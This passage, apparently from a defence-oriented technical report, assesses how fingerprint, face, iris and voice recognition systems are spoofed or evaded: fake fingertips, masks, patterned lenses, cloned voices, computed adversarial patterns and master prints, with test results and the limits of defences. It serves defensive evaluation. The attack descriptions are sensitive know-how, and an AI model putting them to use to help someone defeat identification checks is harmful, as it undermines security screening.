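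IAPAR = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

So 3 per cent of tries succeed. If the attacker can make five independent tries, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^5 ≈ 0.14

or about 14 per cent. Five tries with the same fake are not really independent, since a bad fake will probably fail all five times. An attacker who brings five different fakes comes closer to the formula, which is a good reason for a device to call a guard after two or three failures. The 60 per cent also has to come from fakes that have already passed PAD. A fake good enough to pass may be likelier to match as well, so testers should attack the whole system and not multiply figures from separate tests.

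PAD also stops some genuine users. With a BPCER of 2 per cent, a gate used by 10,000 genuine people a day stops 200 of them. Attackers are rare, so most PAD alarms will be false, as with a watchlist.

### Signs of living tissue

Hardware PAD measures something that the matcher does not use. Skin reflects some wavelengths of light differently from paper or plastic, so a fake that looks right in visible light may look wrong in near-infrared. A depth sensor can show that a photograph is flat, and a thermal camera can detect the heat of a face. For fingers, sensors can detect veins and moving blood, and measure how light penetrates the skin. *Sensors and Sensibility* (Bhagi, 2020) describes prototypes from the University of Southern California that combined several of these signals, with lamps of different wavelengths flashing in step with the cameras. The researchers reasoned that an attacker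 might fool one kind of sensor but not all of them at once.

Software PAD analyses what the ordinary sensor records. Developers train a classifier on examples labelled genuine or fake, and it learns which details separate the two, such as the grain of a printed image or the edge of a screen. Software PAD costs little and can run on equipment already in service. Some systems also ask the person to blink or turn their head, which a printed photograph can't do.

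The California prototypes were part of Odin, a programme set up by IARPA, the intelligence research agency that also runs BRIAR. IARPA's *Odin* (2021) lists three other lead teams, from Michigan State University, HID Global and SRI International, with NIST and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as testers. The programme aimed to detect 97 per cent of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent. At the gate above, that rate would produce 20 false alarms a day instead of 200.

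Biometric Update's *Substantial improvements to biometric spoof attack detection possible in short term* reports that the November 2019 round of tests involved 699 people, 977 fakes and disguises and 244,789 trials, after two rounds with just under 400 people each. According to IARPA, the methods met or exceeded the programme's goals and are ready for use in real applications. During three weeks at Johns Hopkins, the California team's systems detected attacks with an accuracy of 100 per cent for faces, 99.36 per cent for irises and 99.08 per cent for fingerprints.

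These results are the best evidence that hardware PAD can work, but they have three limitations for a buyer. An accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, so a detector that missed half of all attacks could still be 99 per cent accurate if only 2 per cent of trials were attacks. Every attack in Odin's tests came from published sources, including academic journals and YouTube, so the results may not hold for new attacks devised by an enemy. The California systems were laboratory-built stations with several cameras and lamps, and a one-kilogram handheld has little room for those.

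### Fingerprints

An optical fingerprint scanner records where the ridges of the finger touch its plate. The matcher compares only the ridge pattern, so an artificial fingertip with the right ridges can produce a matching image. Attackers mainly use artificial fingertips to impersonate someone, but one with a stranger's pattern could also hide the wearer's own.

The latest edition of LivDet, a competition for software that detects fake fingerprints, tested entries on two contact scanners and four models of phone. For the first time, the organisers gave the teams no training data, so that nobody could tune an entry to the test. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025), in *LivDet2025*, report these results for the contact scanners, where the last two columns cover the whole system, PAD and matcher together:

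| Entry | Fakes accepted by PAD (APCER) | Genuine fingers rejected by PAD (BPCER) | Fakes accepted by the whole system (IAPAR) | Genuine users refused by the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | 27.3% | 1.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Dermalog | 96.2% | 1.0% | 50.7% | 18.8% |
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

UNIFESP's system had the lowest IAPAR, but only because it rejected almost everyone, including genuine users. JIIOV's was the only usable compromise between rejecting fakes and accepting genuine users. Its IAPAR was about 60 per cent of its APCER, the same proportion as in the example above, but its PAD missed over a quarter of fakes, compared with a twentieth in that example.

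A newer way of making fakes, which needs less cooperation from the finger's owner, caused much of the trouble. JIIOV's PAD missed about 7 per cent of conventional fakes and between 46 and 49 per cent of the newer ones. For the newer fakes, its IAPAR was 26 per cent on one scanner and 30 per cent on the other. At 30 per cent, an attacker making five independent tries would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

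Settings may matter as much as the algorithm. In a separate part of the competition, Dermalog's entry missed only 1 to 3 per cent of conventional fakes but 40 to 58 per cent of the newer ones.

Only Dermalog entered the contactless part, in which a phone camera replaces the scanner. Its software was at least 95 per cent accurate on two iPhones and a Samsung, but only 56 per cent on a Huawei, where it rejected 93 per cent of genuine fingers. Its training data had included data from the sensors on which it did well. An army that installs a fingerprint app on whatever Android phones it has, an option the maker of Identifi offers, should therefore test PAD on each model.

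People can damage their fingertips to evade identification. Scars and burns remove or distort ridges, so the search may miss the person's old record. A check for living tissue will pass the finger because it is still alive. LivDet tests only artificial prints, so its results don't show how well software detects deliberate damage. Accidents and manual work leave similar marks, so a soldier who sees them has grounds for a second check but no proof of an attack. Taking all ten fingerprints helps here too, as does scanning the irises.

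### Faces

An ordinary camera records the light that a face reflects, and a photograph or a tablet screen can send back nearly the same pattern. Photographs therefore serve impersonation. A mask can serve either aim, depending on whether it resembles a particular person. Make-up changes the apparent shape of a face through light and shade, and hiding one's own features this way is easier than copying someone else's. (Attackers can also wear patterns that a computer has calculated to mislead the matcher, which are adversarial examples.)

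In NIST's early 2023 evaluation of face PAD, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The test set contained about 20,000 images and videos of nine types of attack, and 21,000 of genuine faces. All 82 algorithms were designed to detect impersonation, and 27 also had a separate function for detecting evasion. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed in still images, with the threshold set to reject 1 per cent of genuine faces.

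| Type of attack | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
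| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. It identified the other types only by number, because naming them would tell attackers what works and let developers tune their software to the test.

No single product achieved all these results, since the best algorithm differed from row to row. The zeros may also understate the true miss rates. NIST had 207 images of silicone masks, and an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would still have about a one in eight chance of catching them all.

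The two photograph rows come from the same attacks. The zoomed versions left the frame of the picture and the attacker's hands out of view, and error rates rose for every algorithm. Some of the software had evidently relied on these cues, which an attacker can keep out of the shot.

For undisclosed type 4, a stricter setting catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine faces. The best algorithm for detecting evasion missed 62 per cent of these attacks when limited to rejecting 1 per cent of genuine faces. A different algorithm, set to miss only 1 per cent of the attacks, rejected 19 per cent of genuine faces. At that rate, a gate used by 10,000 genuine people a day would wrongly reject 1,900 of them.

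Many algorithms made fewer errors with a video than with one still from the same session. Adding together the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single one on every impersonation attack and on most evasion attacks. Neither measure needs new sensors, so a base gate could use both if its computer is fast enough. NIST found no obvious pattern across the algorithms of false alarms falling on one race or sex.

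The evaluation is more than three years old, and the best products have probably improved. It also left out depth sensors, infrared light and requests for the person to move, so its results understate the performance of a gate that has them. But the people in the pictures sat in the middle of the frame with neutral expressions, and those conditions are easier than a queue at a checkpoint.

Make-up causes a further difficulty that a better camera may not solve. Odin's testers employed make-up artists trained to challenge the algorithms, and found that people wearing make-up with no intent to deceive could also set off the detectors, according to Biometric Update. A detector strict enough to catch a skilled disguise may therefore stop many people wearing ordinary make-up.

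### Irises and altered eyes

An iris camera records the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil, usually in near-infrared light. An attacker can use a printed or displayed picture of someone's eye to reproduce that texture and impersonate them. A patterned contact lens covers the wearer's own iris texture with a printed one. The printed pattern rarely resembles any particular person's iris, so attackers would mainly use these lenses to avoid being recognised, though most people who wear them only want a different eye colour.

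Cosmetic corneal colouring, or keratopigmentation, is a more lasting change. A surgeon puts pigment into the cornea, the clear layer in front of the iris, to change the eye's apparent colour. Alafaleq, van Haselen and Ferrari, in *The safety and effectiveness of a novel annular keratopigmentation technique*, surveyed people who had the operation for purely aesthetic reasons, who rated the result 8.1 out of 10 on average. Jorge Alió (2026), a surgeon who described the cosmetic version in 2016, writes that iris recognition is impossible in these eyes.

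That is a surgeon's judgement, not the result of a matching test. Pigments differ in composition and density, and some may let more infrared through than others. But specialists take the matter seriously. NIST's *Speaker List/Agenda for June 25, 2026 IEG General, Annual Meeting* (2026) lists three talks on the procedure, one of them on examples from the field.

Someone on a watchlist could have their corneas surgically coloured after enrolment and return with eyes that no longer match their record. Software that reports "no match" would be treating an unreadable iris as a clean record. It should report that the iris is unusable, so that the soldier takes fingerprints instead. It should do the same for a new applicant with coloured corneas, who may already have a record under another name.

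Illness and surgery can alter an eye too. *Iris recognition in cases of eye pathology* (Trokielewicz, Czajka and Maciejewicz, 2018) used almost 3,000 images of 230 irises to study how more than 20 conditions, including cataract, glaucoma and diseases of the cornea, affect recognition. Results after cataract surgery conflict. *Phacoemulsification Cataract Surgery Affects the Discriminative Capacity of Iris Pattern Recognition* found that matching became significantly worse, while *Does Cataract Surgery Influence Iris-Based Biometric Authentication?* reported perfect identification in 95 per cent of patients. Even in the second study, one patient in 20 was not identified perfectly, so an altered eye is weak evidence of bad intent, particularly in an older person.

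The iris version of LivDet shows uneven progress against fakes. In 2020, the best entry missed 59.1 per cent of attacks while rejecting 0.46 per cent of genuine eyes, according to *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020). In the latest edition, in 2025, the German company Dermalog won every part against six other entrants. Its software was 99.99 per cent accurate in catching modern patterned contact lenses, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*. The industry still found it hard to detect two other kinds of fake, the printed, displayed and doll's eyes that a payments company had met or expected to meet, and iris images that software had blended from two people. Only Dermalog submitted a complete system for laboratory staff to attack, so buyers cannot compare it with its rivals on that test.

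### Voices

A voice matcher compares features that depend on the speaker's vocal tract and habits of speech, and a loudspeaker can reproduce these well enough to match. An attacker can replay a recording of the victim, use text-to-speech software to generate new sentences in the victim's voice, or use voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another's. All three can be used to impersonate the victim. Voice conversion can also help a speaker evade identification, because it removes the speaker's own voice from the signal.

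The main public tests of software for detecting voice attacks are the ASVspoof challenges. The organisers' evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), included a task in which software had to tell live speech from recordings replayed in the same real rooms, on devices of varying quality. Their results paper, also called *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), reports that these replays were hard to detect. An echo or hum in a recording may come from a loudspeaker or from the room. Replay is the simplest voice attack, since it needs only a recording and something to play it on.

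The latest challenge, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on artificial speech. The organisers collected speech and attacks from many contributors and first tested the attacks on stand-in detectors, so that weak attacks would not inflate the entrants' results. One track tested detectors alone and the other tested them together with speaker verification. The training data contained fakes from eight text-to-speech methods, and the final test contained sixteen other attacks, including voice conversion and adversarial examples, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The organisers also compressed the speech in various ways, as a telephone network would, which can remove the faint traces that detectors rely on.

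The attacks seriously weakened the organisers' baseline systems, but the entrants' systems did much better. Speech synthesis has advanced since 2024, so a detector that did well then needs testing against current synthetic voices.

A cloned voice is difficult to use when a soldier with the Army's new NXGBCC kit holds the microphone and watches the person speak. Over a radio or telephone, the soldier cannot see the speaker. Asking the caller to repeat an unexpected phrase would defeat a simple recording, but not software that converts the attacker's voice into another person's as he talks. A voice match over a radio or telephone should therefore not be enough to open a gate.

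### Attacks missing from the training data

The newer fingerprint fakes and the zoomed photographs exposed the same weakness in software PAD. A classifier learns whatever separates the genuine examples from the fakes in its training data. If all the fakes are printed on paper, it can succeed by learning to recognise paper, without learning anything about living eyes. It may then accept a glass eye because it detects no paper.

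The LivDet-Iris competition of 2023 included an experiment that shows this well. Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues (2023), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, trained four kinds of neural network with and without computer-generated irises among the fakes. Without them, the networks missed at least 87 per cent of the generated irises in the test. With them, they missed 11 per cent at worst and usually under 3 per cent. All the networks rejected fewer than 1 per cent of genuine eyes. The generated images were therefore easy to detect for a network that had seen some before. (Attackers are more likely to feed such images in behind the sensor than to show them to a camera.)

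Detectors also miss physical fakes of types that were absent from their training data. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, found that a common type of network missed 0.7 per cent of attacks when its training data included every type. They then left one of seven categories out of the training data at a time and tested the network on that category. On average it missed 78 per cent of these attacks, with the threshold again set to reject 1 per cent of genuine eyes. It missed 55 per cent of printed eyes, 92 per cent of patterned lenses and 99 per cent of artificial eyes.

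Some of that gap probably comes from the difference in training data, since the network in the first test learned from 20,000 images and those in the second drew on a collection of only 765. But the size of the training set can't explain why the results differed so much between attack types. The researchers also used records of human examiners' eye movements to train networks to concentrate on the parts of the image the examiners had looked at. The best version reduced the average miss rate to about 67 per cent, which is still too high to be useful at a gate.

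Large general-purpose vision models do not solve the problem either. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, tested five of them on 81,024 infrared images. When the training data contained no patterned lenses, the models' error rates approached 50 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Fine-tuning the models on known attacks often made them worse at detecting unknown ones. The researchers attribute these failures to the models learning to ignore small variations in texture and lighting, which helps them recognise objects in different conditions but discards the evidence that an eye is fake.

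The models were more accurate with cameras absent from their training data if that data included the same types of attack, and the lowest error rate was 1.8 per cent. Most failed when they were trained on infrared images and tested on visible-light ones. US Special Operations Command wants to capture irises with ordinary phone cameras, which record visible light, so PAD trained on infrared images may be of little use there.

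Developers can instead model only genuine presentations and reject anything unusual. Odin's researchers used this approach alongside detectors for known attacks. It does not require examples of every fake, but it may reject patients with diseased eyes as well as attackers. Developers can also keep adding new attacks to the training data, though somebody has to discover each attack first. Dermalog's score on patterned lenses suggests that such training works for a well-known attack.

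### Does a watching soldier make PAD unnecessary?

A soldier supervising the capture can spot some attacks, so some officers may feel that PAD is for unattended machines. The soldier can see the edges of a photograph held in front of a face when the camera has cropped them out, look at a person's fingertips, and ask someone to take off a hat or remove a contact lens. Ngan and colleagues give unsupervised capture as the main reason for concern about attacks on face recognition.

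People are much worse at judging the image itself. In the 2023 iris competition, 300 people recruited online each judged whether the eyes in 50 images were real. They accepted 30 per cent of the printed eyes and 7 per cent of the doll's eyes and similar fakes, and they rejected 38 per cent of the genuine ones. Their average error rate was about 40 per cent. One of the organisers' networks, trained on similar attacks, accepted none of those physical fakes and rejected 0.3 per cent of genuine eyes.

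The volunteers were not soldiers, and they judged infrared close-ups of eyes without seeing the rest of the person. A trained guard would surely be better at spotting a doll's eye, because the guard would see someone holding it up on a stick. The test included only four images of patterned lenses, so it provides very little evidence about them.

Still, a guard may struggle to notice the less obvious attacks. A good patterned contact lens looks natural, and a coloured cornea is part of a real eye. A thin fingertip cover is easy to miss when the soldier is watching the screen, especially on the two-hundredth driver of the day. The guard and the software fail on different attacks, so using both is safer than using either alone. Supervision is a better reason to use a cheaper PAD, with a threshold that stops fewer genuine people, than to use none. A trial with real soldiers and concealed fakes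 would show how far PAD could be relaxed, and armies could run one on their own bases at little cost.

### Capture at a distance

Most of the checks described here work only at close range, and some require the person's cooperation. A camera on a tower cannot measure how light penetrates a finger, and its operators cannot ask a passer-by to blink without revealing the camera.

A lamp beam that spreads out evenly covers 100 times as much area at 20 metres as at 2 metres, so a face receives a hundredth of the light. Infrared checks that work at a gate may be impossible at that distance without a much stronger lamp, which could be unsafe for anyone standing near it. Most depth sensors also become less precise with distance, and a thermal camera captures each face with fewer pixels. The slight changes in skin colour caused by the pulse are hard to detect when the person is walking and the air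 is shimmering.

That leaves software PAD, which has to work with the same poor image as the matcher. The grain of a printed photo or the edge of a mask may be smaller than a pixel, and blur caused by warm air can hide these signs or create similar ones. The smallest images in NIST's tests were 640 by 480 pixels and showed a cooperative person near the middle, so the error rates from those tests do not apply to a face that is 10 pixels wide.

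Impersonation is less useful against long-range cameras because they seldom control entry through a door. Evasion is easier at long range because a hat, scarf or protective mask attracts no attention in a winter crowd. If a long-range system raises an alarm, guards can stop the person and check their fingerprints. A wanted person in a good disguise raises no alarm, so guards will check them only if they are also stopping people at random or for other reasons.

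## Adversarial examples: patterns computed to mislead the matching software

An adversarial example is an input with a small or localised change computed to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. A person can judge by eye how a silicone mask or heavy make-up changes a face. With an adversarial example, a guard may see the same face as before, perhaps with odd glasses or a patterned sticker, while the software matches it to someone else or to no one. The attacker can alter the pixels of a digital image, or print, paint or display a pattern in front of the camera. Neither method requires earlier access to the software, unlike a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training.

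### How a matcher scores two faces

Modern face matchers use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, which serves as the template. In a typical system, described in Mahmoudifar (2026), *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, one program finds the face, crops the picture and aligns it, and a network then converts the crop into 512 numbers. Developers train such networks so that vectors from photographs of the same person point in nearly the same direction and vectors from photographs of different people point in different directions.

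The matcher compares the directions by cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. For ArcFace, a face recognition model that researchers often attack, Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, give a threshold of 0.36 at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 per cent.

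An attacker can treat this score as a quantity to optimise. Let f be the network, x the attacker's image and δ the change to it. An impersonator solves

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_target)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

and an evader solves

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_own)), with the same limit

where x_target is a photograph of the victim and x_own is the attacker's own enrolled photograph. The limit ε is the most that any pixel may change, and a small ε keeps the alteration hard to notice. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition*, turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that produces a false match. They use the average size of that change to measure how robust a matcher is.

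### Why tiny changes add up

Imagine a much simpler matcher that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the attacker may change each by at most ε = 0.03, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change adds only 0.00003 to the score, but they all push it the same way:

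10,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.3

A stranger who scored 0.10 now scores 0.40 and clears a threshold of 0.35.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about √10,000 × 0.00003 = 0.003, a hundredth as much. A matcher can therefore work despite ordinary camera noise and still fail against a computed pattern that looks no worse.

A real network's score behaves roughly as if the network were linear when the changes to the image are small, and the attacker can recalculate the weights after each small step. Mahmoudifar tested two attacks on 400 pairs of photographs that the system had judged correctly, altering one image in each pair. When each pixel could change by little more than one brightness level, the stronger attack reversed 66 per cent of the decisions. When the limit was a fifth of that, it reversed 9.5 per cent.

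Impersonation succeeded more often than evasion in this test. It turned 82.5 per cent of the pairs showing different people into matches, while evasion stopped 49.5 per cent of the pairs showing the same person from matching. The threshold explains much of the difference. Mahmoudifar set it at about 0.23, where the system accepted 8 per cent of strangers before any attack. On average, pairs of strangers scored −0.01 and had to rise by 0.24, while genuine pairs scored 0.61 and had to fall by 0.38. With a threshold above 0.30, evasion would have required the smaller change in score.

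Deb and colleagues consider evasion generally more effective than impersonation, as one would expect at the stricter thresholds that security systems use. A gallery as large as ABIS's needs a very strict threshold, which makes impersonation harder but also means that a wanted person has to lower their own score by less to avoid a match.

### What the attacker has to know

Mahmoudifar's attacks relied on a complete copy of the network, from which an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2025) doubt that real attackers often have the access needed for such "white-box" attacks, since developers usually keep their models' parameters private. RAND, an American research institute, called white-box attacks delivered digitally a "best-case scenario" for the attacker in a study of attacks on US defence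 AI. A face matcher on a handheld is less well protected than one on a guarded server, because an enemy who captures the handheld may be able to extract the model.

Without a copy, an attacker may still be able to submit images to the matcher and keep the changes that move the score in the right direction. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, computed a pattern this way with between 10,000 and 20,000 queries. Under the limits they list for commercial services, 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours at 20 a minute and 17 minutes at 10 a second, so a speed limit alone is a weak defence. Hiding the score helps, but other researchers have succeeded using only the final decision, which according to Deb and colleagues takes at least 1,000 queries. Nobody could make that many attempts in front of a guard,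 but the danger is greater if the same software is on sale, because the attacker can buy a copy and experiment in private.

The last option needs no contact with the target. The attacker computes the pattern against a public model and relies on transfer, the tendency of a pattern made for one model to mislead others. Transfer works because networks trained for the same task on similar photographs learn to use similar features. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested five face recognition systems and found that knowing a system's architecture helped such an attacker much more than knowing its training data. An army therefore has some reason not to publish which matcher its gates use, though it needs to know this itself.

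### Why worn patterns lose strength

An attacker who edits a digital image controls every pixel, but a pattern worn on the face can be distorted by the printing or painting, the light at the gate, the lens, the sensor and image compression. In the linear example, losing only a fifth of the effect would reduce the shift from 0.3 to 0.24, so the stranger would score 0.34 and fail.

Turning the head by 60 degrees halves the apparent width of a flat pattern and moves it relative to the eyes and nose. Sunlight from one side brightens half of the pattern and leaves the rest in shade, and a yellowish lamp shifts its colours. Distance removes fine detail. If a camera captures 100 pixels across a face at 10 metres, each pixel covers about 1.5 millimetres of skin, so a stripe 5 millimetres wide is about three pixels across. At 100 metres the same stripe covers a third of a pixel and blends into its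 surroundings.

Attackers compensate by making large changes to a small area. In the linear example, a pair of glasses that covers 600 pixels and changes each by 0.5 moves the score by 0.3, as much as changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.03. They can also optimise a pattern for its average effect over many simulated angles, sizes and lighting conditions. The resulting pattern is somewhat weaker under perfect conditions but still works under ordinary ones.

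In the best-known early demonstration, in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. AdvHat, by Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko, later did so with a sticker on a hat. Deb and colleagues point out that both were white-box attacks, which they consider unrealistic, and that a human operator would probably notice most worn patterns. In 2022, Alon Zolfi and colleagues printed a pattern on a fabric face mask. Kaznacheev and colleagues report that the mask cut the rate at which a surveillance camera system recognised wearers to 3.34 per cent. A mask draws less attention than patterned glasses, particularly during an epidemic.

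### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

Three recent experiments assumed that the attacker knows less, and all three tested only evasion. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Luxembourg Army, tested computed patterns painted on 20 people. The researchers took 1,120 photographs under steady light, at two distances and in five poses, and ran them through ten research models.

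Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face recognition camera without knowing anything about its software. They computed patterns against three public models, then had five volunteers hold up a phone displaying the patterns. They ran 125 trials for each method. Kaznacheev and colleagues computed a patch by querying ArcFace, printed it, and filmed ten people wearing it as they walked towards a camera and turned their heads by up to 15 degrees. They also tried the patch on FaceNet, another well-known model, which they had not queried.

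| Test | People | Matcher | Failures with a computed pattern | Failures with an uncomputed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face paint (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | 20 | Ten research models, average | 20% of comparisons | 5% of comparisons |
| Phone screen (Leonenkova and colleagues) | 5 | Commercial camera | 48% and 56% of trials, for two versions | No rate published |
| Printed patch (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 10 | ArcFace | 63–72% of video frames | 6% of images, digital test |
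| Printed patch (Kaznacheev and colleagues) | 10 | FaceNet | 92–99% of video frames | 64–68% of images, digital test |

The last column shows how much of an effect comes from the computation and how much from having something on one's face. FaceNet did badly against the computed patch, but it also failed on about two thirds of images in which the researchers had simply pasted a piece of a stranger's face over the same spot. Its failure rate of over 90 per cent is therefore poor evidence of transfer. The ArcFace result is more convincing, because the pasted piece had hardly any effect on that model. (Kaznacheev and colleagues report results for indoor and outdoor light, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the test as indoor only, so the outdoor figures deserve little weight.)

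The face paint results show that a pattern can be much less effective on a real face than in an edited photograph. When the researchers used an image generator to add their best pattern to photographs, the models' average accuracy fell to 26 per cent. On real faces, the same pattern reduced it only from 99.5 to 80 per cent. Results also differed greatly between models. One version of FaceNet recognised 49 per cent of the painted faces and the most resistant model recognised 97 per cent, so a buyer cannot infer a product's resistance from the average.

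Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that the paint would work better against systems with stricter thresholds. Several of their volunteers could no longer unlock their own phones. Paint applied in patterns that were not computed raised the error rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent, so even without an attack, a face recognition gate may turn away about ten times as many soldiers as usual when a unit returns from an exercise in camouflage paint.

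The commercial camera is the closest of these targets to a device an army might buy. Earlier methods, shown on the same phone screen, fooled it in 24 to 28 per cent of trials (28 per cent for the pattern designed for face masks), and the new ones roughly doubled that. Leonenkova and colleagues note that a blank screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people. But with only five volunteers, the difference between 48 and 56 per cent means very little, and any guard would question a person holding a phone against their mouth.

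Failure rates per frame overstate the threat that a patch poses to a video system. If a patch defeats the matcher in 65 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it does so in ten frames in a row is 0.65^10, or about 1.3 per cent. The real chance is higher because successive frames of one person are far from independent, but the patch still has to work for the whole time a wanted person is in view. Checking more frames also gives innocent people more chances to set off a false alarm.

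A scarf would be simpler for most evaders. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face usually gives stronger anonymity than their paint, which they present as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. A computed pattern is mainly useful where guards forbid face coverings, and there it has to be inconspicuous enough for the guards to ignore.

Impersonation with a worn pattern could do more harm, because it could let the wearer in. It is also harder, since the pattern has to make the software match the wearer to one particular person and keep doing so as the wearer moves. The high success rate in Mahmoudifar's digital test is little evidence of what would happen at a gate with a camera, but it does apply to an attacker who can feed an altered image in behind the sensor.

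### Fingerprints and irises

Most of the research has been on faces, partly because face matchers depend almost entirely on learned features. *Biometrics: Trust, but Verify* (Jain, Deb and Engelsma, 2021) explains that fingerprint and iris matchers can instead use hand-designed features. A traditional fingerprint matcher compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and a traditional iris matcher compares a code of ones and zeros. Faint noise across an image will not necessarily create or remove a minutia, so the pixel changes that defeat a face network may have little effect on these matchers.

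Hand-designed features can still be attacked. Deb and colleagues extended their method to fingerprints by computing how to shift the minutiae and distort the ridges, and report that the altered digital images evaded fingerprint matchers. Their result therefore applies to images that bypass the scanner or are inserted into a database. A person at a scanner would have to reshape the ridges on a real finger.

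An iris attack at the sensor faces a further obstacle, because the pattern must appear in near-infrared light and fit on or in front of an eye. Attacks in near-infrared light are still possible. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif designed wearable patterns that could mislead near-infrared face recognition. Access control systems often use this kind of recognition, which many people had assumed was harder to attack than the ordinary kind. There is much less public evidence from physical tests on irises.

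A biometric system can be vulnerable to adversarial examples whichever matcher it uses, because the software that checks for fakes is often a neural network. An attacker with a fake fingerprint or a printed image of an eye could add a pattern computed to make that network accept the fake as real. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which computed masks evaded both face matchers and anti-spoofing software. Voice systems are also vulnerable, so the latest ASVspoof challenge included adversarial attacks.

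### Master prints and master faces

A master print or master face is an artificial fingerprint or face computed to match as many people as possible, whereas most impersonators copy a particular person. At an FMR of 0.1 per cent, an average print matches one stranger in 1,000, but some prints are much less distinctive, and an optimiser can search for the least distinctive one.

Phones made this attack worth trying because their small sensors record only part of a finger, which contains fewer features, and because the phones store several partial prints for each user. If a phone holds 12 partial prints and accepts a match with any of them, a stranger's chance of matching rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, even without a computed print. In 2018, researchers at New York University and Michigan State University generated partial prints that matched more than one in five people at an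 FMR of 0.1 per cent. When they tightened the FMR to 0.01 per cent, the best print matched only about one person in a hundred.

Military scanners that take several whole fingers are much less exposed. If one artificial finger matched a fifth of people, and four such fingers matched independently, all four would match the same person in about one case in 600 (0.2^4). A device that accepts a single finger pressed on a small sensor is a greater concern for a soldier.

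Master faces now look less threatening than they first did. In 2021, researchers at Tel Aviv University matched over 40 per cent of the people in a public photograph collection with fewer than ten artificial faces. A year later, Philipp Terhörst and colleagues tested such faces on six newer matchers and larger collections. Against matchers not used to create them, the faces succeeded about as often as those of ordinary strangers. An attacker would therefore need access to the target matcher, or to one very like it. In a search of a large gallery, a master print or face would also match many unrelated people, and software can easily be set to flag that.

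### What the defences achieve

Defenders can retrain the matcher, clean or check the images it receives, or try to prove a limit on what an attacker can do. Each defence needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the attack was out of date.

Adversarial training adds computed attacks to the training data, labelled with the correct answers. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who developed the stronger attack that Mahmoudifar used, measured the effect in 2017 on small pictures of animals and vehicles. An ordinary network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but only 3.5 per cent under attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 87 and 46 per cent. The attacker knew everything about both networks, so the gain is real. But the trained network still failed more than half the time under attack, and it lost 8 percentage points of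 ordinary accuracy, though face matchers may not lose as much.

The loss may not be inevitable. Xie and colleagues combined adversarial training with a method that makes the network discard irrelevant detail, and report that both robustness and ordinary recognition improved. They tested it on handwritten digits and on a well-known collection of public face photographs that is very easy for current matchers, so they could have missed a loss of accuracy that appears only in harder conditions.

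Adversarial training also protects best against the kinds of attack used in it, so a matcher trained only on faint pixel noise is not prepared for a patterned mask. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to other methods and take longer to train. Tong and colleagues found that patterns on face masks were often effective even against adversarially trained models.

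Input filters are cheaper, because they leave the matcher alone and process each image first. Blurring or recompressing a picture removes fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. Mahmoudifar tried four such filters against the stronger attack:

| Filter | Correct decisions without an attack | Decisions reversed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| JPEG recompression | 99.5% | 40% |
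| Gaussian blur | 99.0% | 44% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.0% | 47% |
| Median filter | 99.75% | 49% |

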